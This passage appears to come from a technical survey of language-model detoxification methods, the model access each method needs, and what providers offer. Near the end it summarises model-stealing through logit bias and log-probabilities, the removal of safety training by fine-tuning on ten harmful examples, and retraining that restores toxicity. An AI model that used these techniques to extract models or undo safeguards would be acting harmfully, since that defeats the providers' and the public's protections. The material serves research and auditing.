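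Some of the rise in toxicity after retraining may be new learning rather than recovery of suppressed behavior. Circuit breakers, a method that disrupts harmful internal representations, lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.332, but retraining on ten toxic examples raised it to 0.678, well above the original score. Retraining the untreated model on the same examples would have helped to separate the two effects.

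According to the REPO paper, REPO erases the representations behind harmful text, while DPO and similar methods only suppress the output. The retraining results support a weaker claim, because three passes over ten examples undo 29% of the toxicity reduction in GPT-2. The model has either kept part of its ability to produce harmful text or can relearn it very quickly.

Another test by Sepahvand and colleagues bears more directly on Lee and colleagues' idea of an offset. They measured the average difference between the activations of the original and detoxified models on toxic text, then removed that direction from the detoxified model's activations during generation. This involves no retraining, so the model can't learn anything new. GPT-2's score rose from 0.206 to 0.308 with REPO and from 0.224 to 0.315 with DPO, undoing about a third of the reduction each time. So in GPT-2, part of REPO's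 effect is also an offset that someone with access to both models can remove. In Gemma, the same procedure changed the score by less than 0.005 for either method, which is encouraging for REPO but doesn't distinguish it from DPO.

REPO changed the model's weights more than DPO did, especially in later layers. But the key and value vectors of the most toxic neurons still had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the originals, and the main change was again in how active those neurons were. By the standard Lee and colleagues used to conclude that DPO bypasses toxicity, REPO mostly bypasses it too.

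Fooling the discriminator shows only that one small network can't find the information at the last layer, not that the information is gone. With a simpler, linear discriminator, the smaller GPT-2 ended with a toxicity score of 0.240 instead of 0.191, so hiding toxicity from the linear discriminator evidently left information that the model could still use. A more powerful discriminator might find more.

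REPO's durability may also be partly due to its training settings. Its learning rate was five times DPO's on both models in the table, and Sepahvand and colleagues cite evidence that models which move further from their original weights are harder to retrain. DPO with a higher learning rate might therefore last longer too, though quality would probably drop somewhat.

The test of harmless retraining was much milder than ordinary use. Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned the detoxified models on 100 non-toxic texts from the same collection that REPO had trained on, and REPO's scores rose by only 0.001. (DPO's score on Gemma rose to 0.304, the same score as after toxic retraining, which may be a copying error.) Hawkins and colleagues used 15,000 instructions on unfamiliar subjects, which is closer to what a developer would do with a downloaded model.

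Both models in the table are also small and had no instruction tuning. Sepahvand and colleagues chose them to analyse individual layers and tokens, and they expect the method to scale. Atil and colleagues used a different method, but their weaker results on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters are a reason for caution. The evidence so far shows that REPO makes toxicity harder to restore in two small models, which does not justify the term "erasure".

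## Gradients used on a model whose weights stay fixed

A developer may want to detoxify a model without changing its weights, for example because one copy serves many customers. Researchers call such a model frozen, whether or not its users can compute gradients. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) applies the term to both GPT-3 and T5. GPT-3's users could steer it only by writing text, so they could not compute gradients. T5 is a Google model with public weights, and the paper's method runs backpropagation through it while leaving those weights unchanged.

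The earlier chain of two weights shows how a gradient can be useful when the weights don't change. Both weights were 2, the input was 0.5, and the gradient for the input was 2.66. A step of size 0.1 on the input alone lowers the input to 0.234. The toxic token's logit then falls from 2 to 0.94 and its probability from 0.665 to 0.41. Both weights are still 2, so the model responds to every other prompt as before. But calculating the gradient required reading both weights.

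### PPLM: new activations for every token

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) developed PPLM in *Plug and Play Language Models* to control the topic, sentiment and toxicity of text from GPT-2 medium. PPLM uses gradients to change the model's activations while its weights stay fixed. Gehman and colleagues included it in their comparison.

PPLM changes $H$, the model's stored record of the text so far. For each token the model has processed, every attention layer keeps two vectors, a key and a value. (These are separate from the key and value vectors of the feed-forward neurons.) To predict the next token, the layer compares a new vector with the stored keys and averages the stored values, giving more weight to closer matches. Earlier text affects later predictions only through $H$, so changing $H$ changes how the model continues the text without changing the words already written.

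For each new token, PPLM starts with a forward pass. A toxicity classifier then uses the average of the model's output vectors to estimate how toxic the text is becoming. The classifier has a single layer, which Dathathri and colleagues trained on labelled online comments.

The classifier should also account for the next token, but drawing that token at random would block the gradient. PPLM instead feeds the model an average of token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the next word is "you" with probability 0.7 and "idiot" with probability 0.3, the model receives 0.7 times the vector for "you" plus 0.3 times the vector for "idiot". This mixture changes smoothly with the probabilities, but it isn't a real word, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it gives a biased estimate.

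A backward pass then carries the classifier's gradient through GPT-2's fixed weights to $H$. With $\Delta H$ for the change to the store, which starts at zero, the update is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(\text{toxic}\mid H+\Delta H)}{\big\|\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(\text{toxic}\mid H+\Delta H)\big\|^{\gamma}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the denominator, which PPLM computes separately for each layer, evens out differences in gradient size. PPLM makes three to ten such updates, runs GPT-2 with the altered store, and samples the next token from the new probabilities. It repeats this procedure for every token, so a 20-token continuation takes between 60 and 200 backward passes, whereas ordinary generation takes none.

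If PPLM followed only the classifier's gradient, it would soon reach activations that the classifier scores as harmless but that produce nonsense. To guard against this, PPLM adds a small penalty for KL divergence from the unmodified model's predictions. It also samples from a blend of the modified probabilities $\tilde p$ and the original ones $p$, proportional to $\tilde p^{\,0.9}\,p^{\,0.1}$ at a typical setting. The blend restrains large changes only mildly. If the updates raise an implausible word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1, the blend lowers it to about 0.05 before rescaling.

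The classifier can also rank finished texts without using gradients. Dathathri and colleagues compared the two uses by asking people whether texts had the intended topic or sentiment.

| Method | Intended topic | Intended sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| Best of several untreated texts | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| Gradient updates | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Gradient updates, best of several texts | 51.7% | 73.7% |

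The gradient made a large difference for topics, which GPT-2 rarely reached by chance. For sentiment, picking the best of several texts generated without the gradient worked about as well, and raters found those texts more fluent (3.65 against 2.79 out of 5). Harmless text is common after most prompts, so detoxification is probably more like the sentiment task. The gradient should help most with prompts that nearly always lead to abuse. In a small toxicity test, PPLM reduced the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6% after prompts that attackers had optimised, but on one of three ordinary prompts the share rose from 8% to 10%.

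Reversing the sign of the update makes the text more toxic, and Lee and colleagues used this to generate the toxic text in each of their DPO pairs.

### Soft prompts and prefixes

PPLM discards its changes after each text. A soft prompt is a short list of input vectors that a developer trains once and then places in front of every user's text. With $P$ for these vectors, $x$ for the text and $y$ for the desired continuation, training solves

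$$\min_P\; -\log p_\theta\big(y\mid [P;x]\big)$$

This is the ordinary next-token loss. The backward pass runs through the whole model, but the update changes only $P$. For the largest T5 model, with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. Lester and colleagues mostly used 100 vectors. On a set of language-understanding tasks, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on the 11-billion-weight model but fell behind it on smaller models.

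Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, give the trained vectors more influence by placing them at every layer. At the prefix positions, the model uses trained numbers in place of the activations it would compute, and later tokens draw on them through attention. Training these numbers directly was unstable, so they generated them from a smaller matrix with an extra network, which they discarded after training. With a prefix of about 250,000 numbers, 0.1% of the model's parameters, GPT-2 described tables of data about as well as it did after full fine-tuning. Prefix-tuning did slightly worse than full fine-tuning at summarising news articles, for which they used a different model.

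Since the model doesn't change, a server can process requests with different prefixes in the same batch. A company could use a detoxifying prefix for a children's service and none for a moderation tool that has to quote abuse. But training even a small prefix takes a lot of memory, because backpropagation has to keep activations from throughout the model. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* that full fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model took 12 times as much memory as running it, and training only a small part of it took six times as much.

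For detoxification, the obvious use of a soft prompt is to train it on harmless text. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, do the opposite. Their method, DetoxiGen, trains 100 vectors on about 160,000 toxic comments, so that GPT-2 Large becomes abusive when the vectors precede a prompt. During generation, the program runs the model both with and without them. If $P_{\text{tox}}$ is the probability of a token with the toxic soft prompt and $P_{\text{gen}}$ its probability without, the new value is

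$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{gen}} + \alpha\,(P_{\text{gen}} - P_{\text{tox}})$$

Niu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.10 without the soft prompt, and the toxic version gives them 0.30 and 0.05. Their new values are −0.90 and 0.35. The program replaces negative values with zero, which rules out the first token, and then rescales the rest to add up to one. It considers only tokens that are already plausible under the unprompted model, which protects fluency.

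On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DetoxiGen lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.115 and raised perplexity only from 25.45 to 27.54. Niu and colleagues report 0.128 for DExperts, which contrasts separately trained models in a similar way, but the difference is too small to mean much. Their toxicity figures for untreated GPT-2 Large match those in the 2022 Quark experiment to three decimals, so they probably took the older methods' scores from earlier papers, and Perspective API may have changed in between. DetoxiGen more clearly saves memory, since it adds 128,000 parameters to a model with 774 million, whereas DExperts has to load additional models.

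*Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control* (2023) points out that methods using a fixed soft prompt or prefix assume a developer can choose the desired attribute in advance, whereas the right stance in a dialogue depends on the other person's message. "I agree" is harmless after most messages but not after a racist one, so a single set of vectors would have to make the model respond differently in the two cases.

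### TIDE: estimating the gradient from scores

PPLM and soft prompts both need a backward pass. Without one, a function's slope can still be estimated by comparing its values at nearby points, which is called a zeroth-order estimate. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) use this to adjust the input vectors, or embeddings, of a single prompt. They call the method TIDE.

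Let $X$ be the prompt's embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the text that the model generates from them. Changing one number at a time would take a separate generation for each of them. A twelve-token prompt for Llama 3.1 8B has 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 numbers, so TIDE changes them all at once with random noise. If $U_i$ is a set of independent random numbers with the same shape as $X$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the noise, the estimate from $N$ such changes is

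$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Suppose the original prompt leads to a score of 0.80, and two noisy versions lead to 0.74 and 0.86. With $\mu = 0.03$, the two fractions are −2 and 2, so $g = U_2 - U_1$. A step against $g$ moves the embeddings towards the noise that lowered toxicity and away from the noise that raised it.

The full procedure for Llama 3.1 8B is as follows:

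1. Generate a continuation from the current embeddings and from each of 16 noisy versions, and score all 17 with Perspective API.
2. Calculate $g$, scale it to length one, and move the embeddings 0.3 against it.
3. If their cosine similarity to the original embeddings has fallen below 0.2, pull them back to that limit.
4. Generate and score a continuation from the new embeddings. Stop if the score is below 0.5, and otherwise repeat, for at most ten steps.

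Each step takes 17 generations, so three steps take 51 for one answer, plus one more to check the result. Llama needed 3.15 steps on average for the most provocative prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, and TIDE cut the share of these prompts that led to a toxic continuation from 62% to 6%. The server can process the 17 texts in a step together, so the delay grows much less than the amount of computation.

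TIDE checks its stopping rule only after a step, so it takes at least one step even on a harmless prompt. It averaged 1.00 steps on BOLD, a set of prompts that almost never led Llama to write anything toxic. Scoring the ordinary continuation first would avoid nearly all of these steps.

These counts also depend on nearly deterministic generation. Saglam and Kalogerias set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to 0.1, so that the model almost always picks its most probable token. At a temperature of 1, the score varies between attempts even when the embeddings stay the same, so they averaged eight continuations for every evaluation. For GPT-2 Large, with eight noisy versions, this meant 72 generations per step.

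### How good is TIDE's direction?

Saglam and Kalogerias call TIDE's direction "near-optimal" under standard assumptions, including that the score changes smoothly with small changes to the embeddings. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this smoothness by querying the model. The assumption is also doubtful at low temperature, because the score then changes in jumps, as it does after small changes to the weights. Averaging over noise smooths out these jumps, but 16 samples give only a very rough average.

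Even if the score were perfectly smooth, the estimate would be poor. For a function that is exactly linear in $D$ numbers, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{D+N+1}}$$

With $N = 16$ and $D = 49{,}152$, this is 0.018, so each step would be about 89 degrees away from the direction it is meant to follow.

Saglam and Kalogerias were also surprised that so few samples were enough, and suggest that detoxification needs only a rough direction. Another explanation is that TIDE works partly by trial and error. Each step gives the model a slightly different input, and the procedure stops as soon as one of the resulting texts scores below 0.5. Their sensitivity test fits this explanation, since raising $N$ from 1 to 128 didn't steadily reduce toxicity. A control that took random steps of the same length, or one that kept the least toxic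 of 51 ordinary samples drawn at a higher temperature, would help separate the two effects. Their comparison with six other methods includes neither control, so the results support TIDE as a procedure more than they support the theory behind it.

### The same estimate for weights and shared prompts

Malladi and colleagues apply a similar estimate to the weights themselves. Their method, MeZO, does change the model, but it avoids the memory cost of backpropagation. At each step, it moves all the weights $\theta$ slightly in a random direction $z$, measures the loss $L$, moves them the same distance the other way, and measures the loss again:

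$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta+\epsilon z)-L(\theta-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\,z$$

Storing $z$ would take as much memory as the model, so MeZO stores only the random seed and regenerates $z$ from it when needed. A single 80 GB GPU can then train a model with 30 billion parameters, compared with 2.7 billion using backpropagation and a standard optimiser. On a 13-billion-parameter model, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or did better, on 7 of 11 language tasks.

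MeZO estimates a gradient over billions of weights, so each estimate is even further from the true gradient than TIDE's. But MeZO takes 20,000 small steps, over which the random errors largely cancel, whereas TIDE takes about three. Malladi and colleagues also argue that the loss of a pretrained model curves appreciably in relatively few directions, and that training speed depends on the number of these directions rather than the number of weights.

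MeZO needs only the value of the objective, so a developer could in principle use it to train directly on a toxicity score. Malladi and colleagues didn't test toxicity, but they tried other objectives that have no usable gradient, with mixed results. On a question-answering task, the trained model scored 78.5 when MeZO optimised the test score and 84.7 when it optimised the ordinary loss. On a task of classifying questions, the figures were 68.6 and 94.3.

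Black-box tuning searches for one soft prompt to use throughout a task. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, used 50 vectors with 1,024 numbers each for RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words. Optimizing all 51,200 numbers without a gradient is too slow, so they optimized 500 and used a fixed random matrix to expand these into a full soft prompt. Their evolutionary algorithm draws 20 candidates from a normal distribution, evaluates them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones, without using finite differences. With a few labelled examples, this outperformed both gradient-trained soft prompts and full fine-tuning on classification tasks. Saglam and Kalogerias cite later work that uses finite differences for soft prompts.

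| Method | What it adjusts | Typical cost | What the result serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | Embeddings of one prompt | 51 generations | One answer |
| MeZO | Weights, or a prefix | 40,000 forward passes | Every later prompt |
| Black-box tuning | A soft prompt, through 500 numbers | 8,000 calls | Every input in one task |

The compute requirements aren't directly comparable, because a forward pass or call can process a batch of examples, and a generation takes one forward pass per token. Still, TIDE would make 8,000 generations for about 157 difficult prompts. A developer who expects many similar requests would probably do better with a shared soft prompt, if they can find one that works for all of them.

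### Whether TIDE is a black-box method

Saglam and Kalogerias present TIDE as a method that treats the model as a black box. It doesn't require gradients, internal activations or even logits, which is an advantage over PPLM and DetoxiGen. It suits someone who runs an open-weight model on software built for fast generation, which often doesn't support backpropagation.

But TIDE needs the prompt's embeddings, which come from a table in the model's weights. Saglam and Kalogerias also used the average length of the table's rows to choose which noise strengths and step sizes to try on each model. Above all, the model has to accept altered embeddings as input. A text interface always uses the original vector for each token, so a customer can't submit a different one.

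When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the altered embeddings back into words, they recovered the original prompt exactly in every case, because each vector had stayed closest to its own token. They present this as a strength, since the user's wording doesn't change. But a customer who can send only text would be sending the original prompt, and would get the same toxic answer.

Black-box tuning makes a similar assumption. Sun and colleagues had services like GPT-3 in mind, but their method requires an interface that accepts a soft prompt as numbers and returns logits. *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a later version, BBTv2, requires still more access because it inserts trained vectors at every intermediate layer. A provider could offer such an interface without revealing the rest of its weights. Without one, a customer can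 change only the words of the prompt, and replacing a word is not a small numerical change from which to estimate a slope.

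## What access each method needs and what providers offer

A provider can offer several kinds of access between a chat window and a full copy of the weights. Each makes additional detoxification methods possible.

### From text to weights

A customer with text access sends a prompt and receives text sampled at random from the model's probabilities. By sending the same prompt many times, the customer can get a rough estimate of those probabilities. If 1% of the model's replies to a prompt open with an insult, a sample of 1,000 replies will contain ten that do, give or take three.

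Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, usually for each generated token and a few of the most likely alternatives. Some also accept a logit bias, a number the provider adds to the logit of a token the customer chooses. In the earlier three-token example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a bias of −2 on the toxic token lowers its probability from 0.665 to 0.212. But the bias applies throughout the reply, so it suppresses a word equally in quotations and insults. Tokens are also often pieces of words, so a model can assemble a banned slur from other pieces.

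The availability of log-probabilities depends on the model as well as the provider. OpenAI added them to its chat interface in December 2023 and later raised the number of alternative tokens from five to 20. Its first reasoning models, released in September 2024, did not return log-probabilities. Google has offered them for some Gemini models. Anthropic launched its Messages interface without them.

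Full logits are a model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 tokens or more. Decoding-time control uses them to recompute the probabilities before each token is drawn. A customer can sometimes recover them from a more limited interface that accepts a bias on chosen tokens and returns only the top log-probabilities. If the interface returns the top five after applying the bias, adding the same large bias to any five tokens brings them to the top, and the differences between their log-probabilities equal the differences between their original logits. When every request includes the same reference token, each one reveals four new logits relative to it, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 requests. Those requests cover only one position in one reply, which makes the method impractical for ordinary generation.

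The other levels give customers access to the model's internals. A customer with access to input embeddings can submit vectors in place of words. One with access to activations can read the intermediate numbers and replace them during the computation. Gradient access lets customers run a backward pass from a loss of their choice, and weight access lets them change the model itself.

The levels of access don't form a strict hierarchy. A training service changes weights for customers who never see them, and DeTox overwrites weights without computing a gradient. The table therefore lists the minimum access each family of methods needs and who has to run the backward pass.

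| Method family | Least access that suffices | Who runs the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt; filtering or ranking finished replies | Text in and out | Nobody |
| Suppressing chosen tokens | Logit bias | Nobody |
| Decoding-time control, such as DExperts | Full logits at every token | Nobody |
| TIDE; black-box tuning | Input embeddings submitted as numbers (and logits for black-box tuning) | Nobody |
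| Steering | Activations, to read and change | Nobody |
| PPLM | Gradients for the activations, which must also be changeable | Developer, at every token |
| Soft prompts and prefixes, including DetoxiGen | Gradients during training; afterwards, a way to insert the trained vectors (and logits for DetoxiGen) | Developer, during training |
| Fine-tuning on clean, self-written or distilled text | A training service that accepts example texts | Provider |
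| DPO | A training service that accepts preference pairs | Provider |
| Policy-gradient training on a toxicity score | A training service that accepts a reward function | Provider |
| NPO | A training service that accepts a custom loss | Provider |
| Quark, IF-Guide, REPO | Gradients and weight changes in the developer's own training program | Developer |
| DeTox | Activations to read and weights to overwrite | Nobody |
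| MeZO | Weights to alter and a loss to measure | Nobody |
| Cleaning or rewriting the pretraining corpus | Control of pretraining | The model's maker |

Published comparisons can leave out some of the access a method needs. Saglam and Kalogerias compare TIDE with 13 earlier methods by whether each needs retraining, gradients during generation, a trained extra component or a prompt template. TIDE appears the least demanding because it needs none of the four, but the comparison has no column for logits, activations or embeddings. A developer choosing a method for an API-only model would have to look those up separately, and would find that TIDE isn't an option.

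### Why backpropagation can't cross a text interface

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each layer by that layer's weights and activations, and a text interface returns neither. Even in a model as simple as the earlier chain of two weights, no number of queries can recover the missing values. The toxic logit in that example was the input $x$ multiplied by $u = 2$ and then by $v = 2$. A model with $u = 1$ and $v = 4$ would produce the same logit, $4x$, for every input.

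| | Original model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic logit for any input $x$ | $4x$ | $4x$ |
| Gradient for $u$ at $x = 0.5$ | 0.665 | 1.33 |
| Gradient for $v$ at $x = 0.5$ | 0.665 | 0.33 |
| Gradient for $x$ at $x = 0.5$ | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Two models can assign the same probabilities to every reply to every prompt and still have different gradients with respect to their weights. A customer cannot tell such models apart by querying them, so even one who saw every logit would not know which way, or how far, to move each weight.

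The gradient with respect to the input depends only on how the output changes with the input. It is therefore the same in both models, and TIDE can estimate it from outputs alone, provided the interface accepts altered embeddings.

Finite differences estimate a gradient without backpropagation. For each weight, one raises it slightly, measures the loss again and divides the change in loss by the change in the weight. A model with 7 billion weights needs 7 billion such measurements, plus one with the original weights. At 100 measurements a second, a single gradient would take more than two years, and training uses thousands of gradients.

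An API customer can't estimate the gradient by altering one weight at a time, however long they have, because an API always runs the provider's weights. MeZO needs far fewer measurements, but it also has to alter the weights. Text output would make the effect of a change hard to measure as well. If a small change to one weight moved a probability of 0.1 by 0.00001, a customer would need billions of sampled replies to distinguish the effect from chance.

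If a method produces text, a developer can avoid this problem by computing gradients on an open-weight model and using the resulting text elsewhere. UniDetox works this way, since GPT-2 XL produces the training text and other models learn from it. A customer could upload the same text to a provider's training service, although Lu, Isonuma and colleagues tested it only on open-weight models. How well the text works on a different model has to be tested, because the gradients describe the model they were computed on.

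### Letting the provider compute the gradient

An API customer can use gradient-based training only through hosted fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations and chooses a base model and a training method. OpenAI updates the weights and returns the name of the new model, which the customer calls like any other. OpenAI also keeps copies of the model from the last three passes over the data and reports the loss and accuracy for each, but the customer never receives the weights or gradients.

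This is enough for some of the methods above. A developer could approximate the method of Wang, Ping and colleagues by collecting the model's own replies to a range of prompts, scoring them with a toxicity classifier and uploading the least toxic half. The match wouldn't be exact, because their best version started from text generated without a prompt, and a chat interface always requires one.

Preference training also needs only a file. In Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, with a limit of 10 million examples. Google recommends fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, then continuing from that version with the pairs. For detoxification, this gives the non-toxic responses a higher probability at the start of the second stage. That probability can still fall later, a problem that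 Razin and colleagues studied. The customer can detect this only if the service reports the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately.

The policy gradient method needs the model's weights but only the numerical value of each reward, so a provider can keep the weights while the customer supplies the reward function. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes this arrangement. Gemini writes several responses to the customer's prompts, the customer's function scores them, and Google updates the model. If the function returned one minus a toxicity score, this process would train the model to be less toxic.

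Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, divides the work differently. The service trains adapters on open-weight models, and the customer writes the training program. For a custom loss, the service returns the log-probabilities of the training tokens. The customer's computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to those log-probabilities and sends it back to the service, which backpropagates it through the model's layers. NPO would fit this design because its loss depends only on the log-probability of the unwanted text and a constant from the original model. REPO's loss depends on internal vectors, so it wouldn't fit. Customers can also download the trained adapters and keep using them if the service closes.

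Detoxification data may itself be abusive, which is a problem on hosted services. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would screen uploaded data for unsafe content. Such a screen could reject DPO pairs because each contains a toxic reply, even though the training is meant to make that reply less likely. Training on a reward avoids this problem because the customer uploads prompts and a scoring function but no toxic replies.

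### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI also excluded those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have the result for little more than a week. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to run a model after its retirement, through a separate arrangement with its sales team.

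The recommended replacement for all four models is GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI told customers it wouldn't add new models to the fine-tuning service while winding it down. A company that detoxified GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning can keep its training data but can't transfer the fine-tuning to GPT-6 Luna. It has to either rely on prompts and filters with the new model or use the data to train again with another provider.

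OpenAI explained in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers, that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". This explanation is plausible for the many customers who used fine-tuning to get a consistent format or tone. It applies less clearly to toxicity, where a developer may care about the rare reply that doesn't follow the instruction. OpenAI doesn't give misuse as a reason in the email.

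Microsoft sells the same models through its own cloud and has kept them available longer. It let customers who had started fine-tuning GPT-4o by 31 March 2026 continue until at least the end of September, and planned to run the resulting models until 31 March 2027. For GPT-4.1, it promised to keep tuned models running for a year after training ends.

### What other providers offer

Among the providers of closed models, Google offers the widest choice of training methods. It made ordinary fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It also offers training on a reward function for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its example. These are all smaller or faster models from the Gemini 3 generation,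 although Google was already selling Gemini 4 by that date.

Google trains adapters rather than the whole model. In preference tuning, the customer can choose among five adapter sizes, and the size limits how much training can change the model. The multilingual experiments by Li, Yong and Bach suggest that DPO may reduce toxicity less when it trains an adapter than when it trains all the weights. A customer disappointed with a small adapter can try a bigger one, but can't train all the weights.

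Amazon largely offers fine-tuning for other companies' open-weight models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's Nova models, whose weights are closed, and seven versions of Meta's Llama. In February 2026, Amazon added training on rewards for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models and for Qwen, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026). SageMaker, a separate Amazon service, added 12 more open-weight models in March. They include gpt-oss-120b, and SageMaker offers DPO for all of them, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). So customers can still apply preference training to an OpenAI model through Amazon, but only because OpenAI published the weights.

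Anthropic offers much less access to its closed models. *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (Anthropic, 2024) announced that customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, then the company's smallest model, through Amazon. It is the only Claude model on Amazon's list of models that customers can fine-tune, and the list gives Oregon as the only region where they could train it. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, Amazon retired the model there on 10 September 2026 and set November dates for the last regions still running it. Sawers had named Claude on Bedrock in May as an alternative for OpenAI's customers, but that option was apparently gone by December.

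Mistral introduced hosted fine-tuning and published training code in June 2024. Developers can also download the weights of several Mistral models and train them on their own hardware, even if Mistral ends the service.

None of these services gives customers access to a closed model's activations or gradients. Customers can influence what the model learns through training data, preference pairs or rewards, but they can't run PPLM, train their own soft prompt or check whether the model's internal representation of toxicity has changed.

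### Why providers withhold more

One reason is that detailed outputs reveal parts of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the public interface for less than $20. They relied on a simple property of that layer. It computes the list of logits $z$ from an internal vector $h$ as

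$$z = Wh$$

where the matrix $W$ has one row for each token and one column for each number in $h$. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and $h$ has 2,000 numbers, every list of 100,000 logits is a mixture of the same 2,000 columns. Someone who collects logits for several thousand prompts will find that after the first 2,000 lists, each new one is a combination of the earlier ones. This reveals the length of $h$. The lists also determine $W$, except for an unknown 2,000-by-2,000 matrix that mixes its columns.

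The attack used log-probabilities and logit bias together, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. It exposed only part of the model, but it gave providers a reason to restrict the outputs that decoding-time control depends on. Log-probabilities also make it easier to train a cheaper imitation, because each one carries more information about the model's output distribution than a single sampled word does.

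Misuse is a more serious concern with gradients and fine-tuning. An attacker can reverse the kind of gradient calculation that lowers toxicity and use it to search for prompts that produce forbidden output. Fine-tuning doesn't require that skill. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples at a cost of under 20 cents. Training on harmless data can also weaken safety to a lesser degree, as GPT-4o-mini's abusive replies after training on Dolly suggest. A provider can screen the data and test the resulting model, but a training service will always let customers change behaviour that the provider chose deliberately.

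It is also cheaper for a provider to serve every customer the same model. Providers usually process requests from different customers in one batch, with software that often can't run backward passes. A fully retrained copy for each customer would occupy its own hardware even when idle. Adapters reduce this cost because customers can share the large original weights. Google Cloud still charges 1.5 times the base model's price to run a tuned Gemini 3 or later model.

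These reasons apply more to some levels of access than to others. Cost is a weak reason to withhold log-probabilities, because the model computes them anyway, but a better reason to withhold PPLM-style access, which takes several backward passes per token. The risk of copying is a strong reason not to release weights, but a weaker reason not to offer a training service that keeps them private. The misuse objection applies most to training services, yet several providers offer them, so they evidently think screening and commercial demand can justify the risk.

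### The case for letting auditors in

The strongest published argument for deeper access concerns auditors, who examine a model on behalf of a government or the public. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They object that text-only testing finds only the failures that the chosen prompts trigger, while someone with gradients can search for the worst prompts directly. An auditor who can read activations may learn why a failure occurs, and one who can fine-tune the model may uncover abilities that its usual behaviour hides. They also ask for access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

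The retraining experiments on GPT-2 medium show how much an auditor's access could matter for toxicity. DPO and REPO had reduced toxicity by nearly the same amount, so an auditor limited to text would have judged the two models about equally safe. Fine-tuning on ten toxic texts then showed that REPO's improvement was more durable, which the auditor couldn't have learned from any number of ordinary prompts.

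Whether that difference should affect an audit depends on how people can use the model. If a company serves fixed weights through an API without fine-tuning, users can't retrain the model, and the rate of toxic replies in ordinary use may matter more. An auditor can estimate that rate with text access alone. If none of 10,000 representative replies is toxic, the true rate is probably below 0.03%. The estimate covers only prompts like those in the test, so an auditor worried about deliberate attacks would still benefit from a gradient search. A retraining test seems essential for a model whose weights are about to become public.

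Casper and colleagues answer the concern about copying by proposing ways to give auditors access to a model without giving them a copy. A provider could run an auditor's computations on its own machines and return the results, or let the auditor work at a secure site. Contracts could forbid disclosure, as they do for financial auditors who see confidential accounts. This seems a good answer for a few identified people doing a limited job, but it doesn't extend easily to thousands of paying customers, whom a provider can't vet or supervise as closely. The argument therefore supports gradient access for auditors, but not a general right for developers to run PPLM on a commercial model.

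### What open weights change, and what they cost

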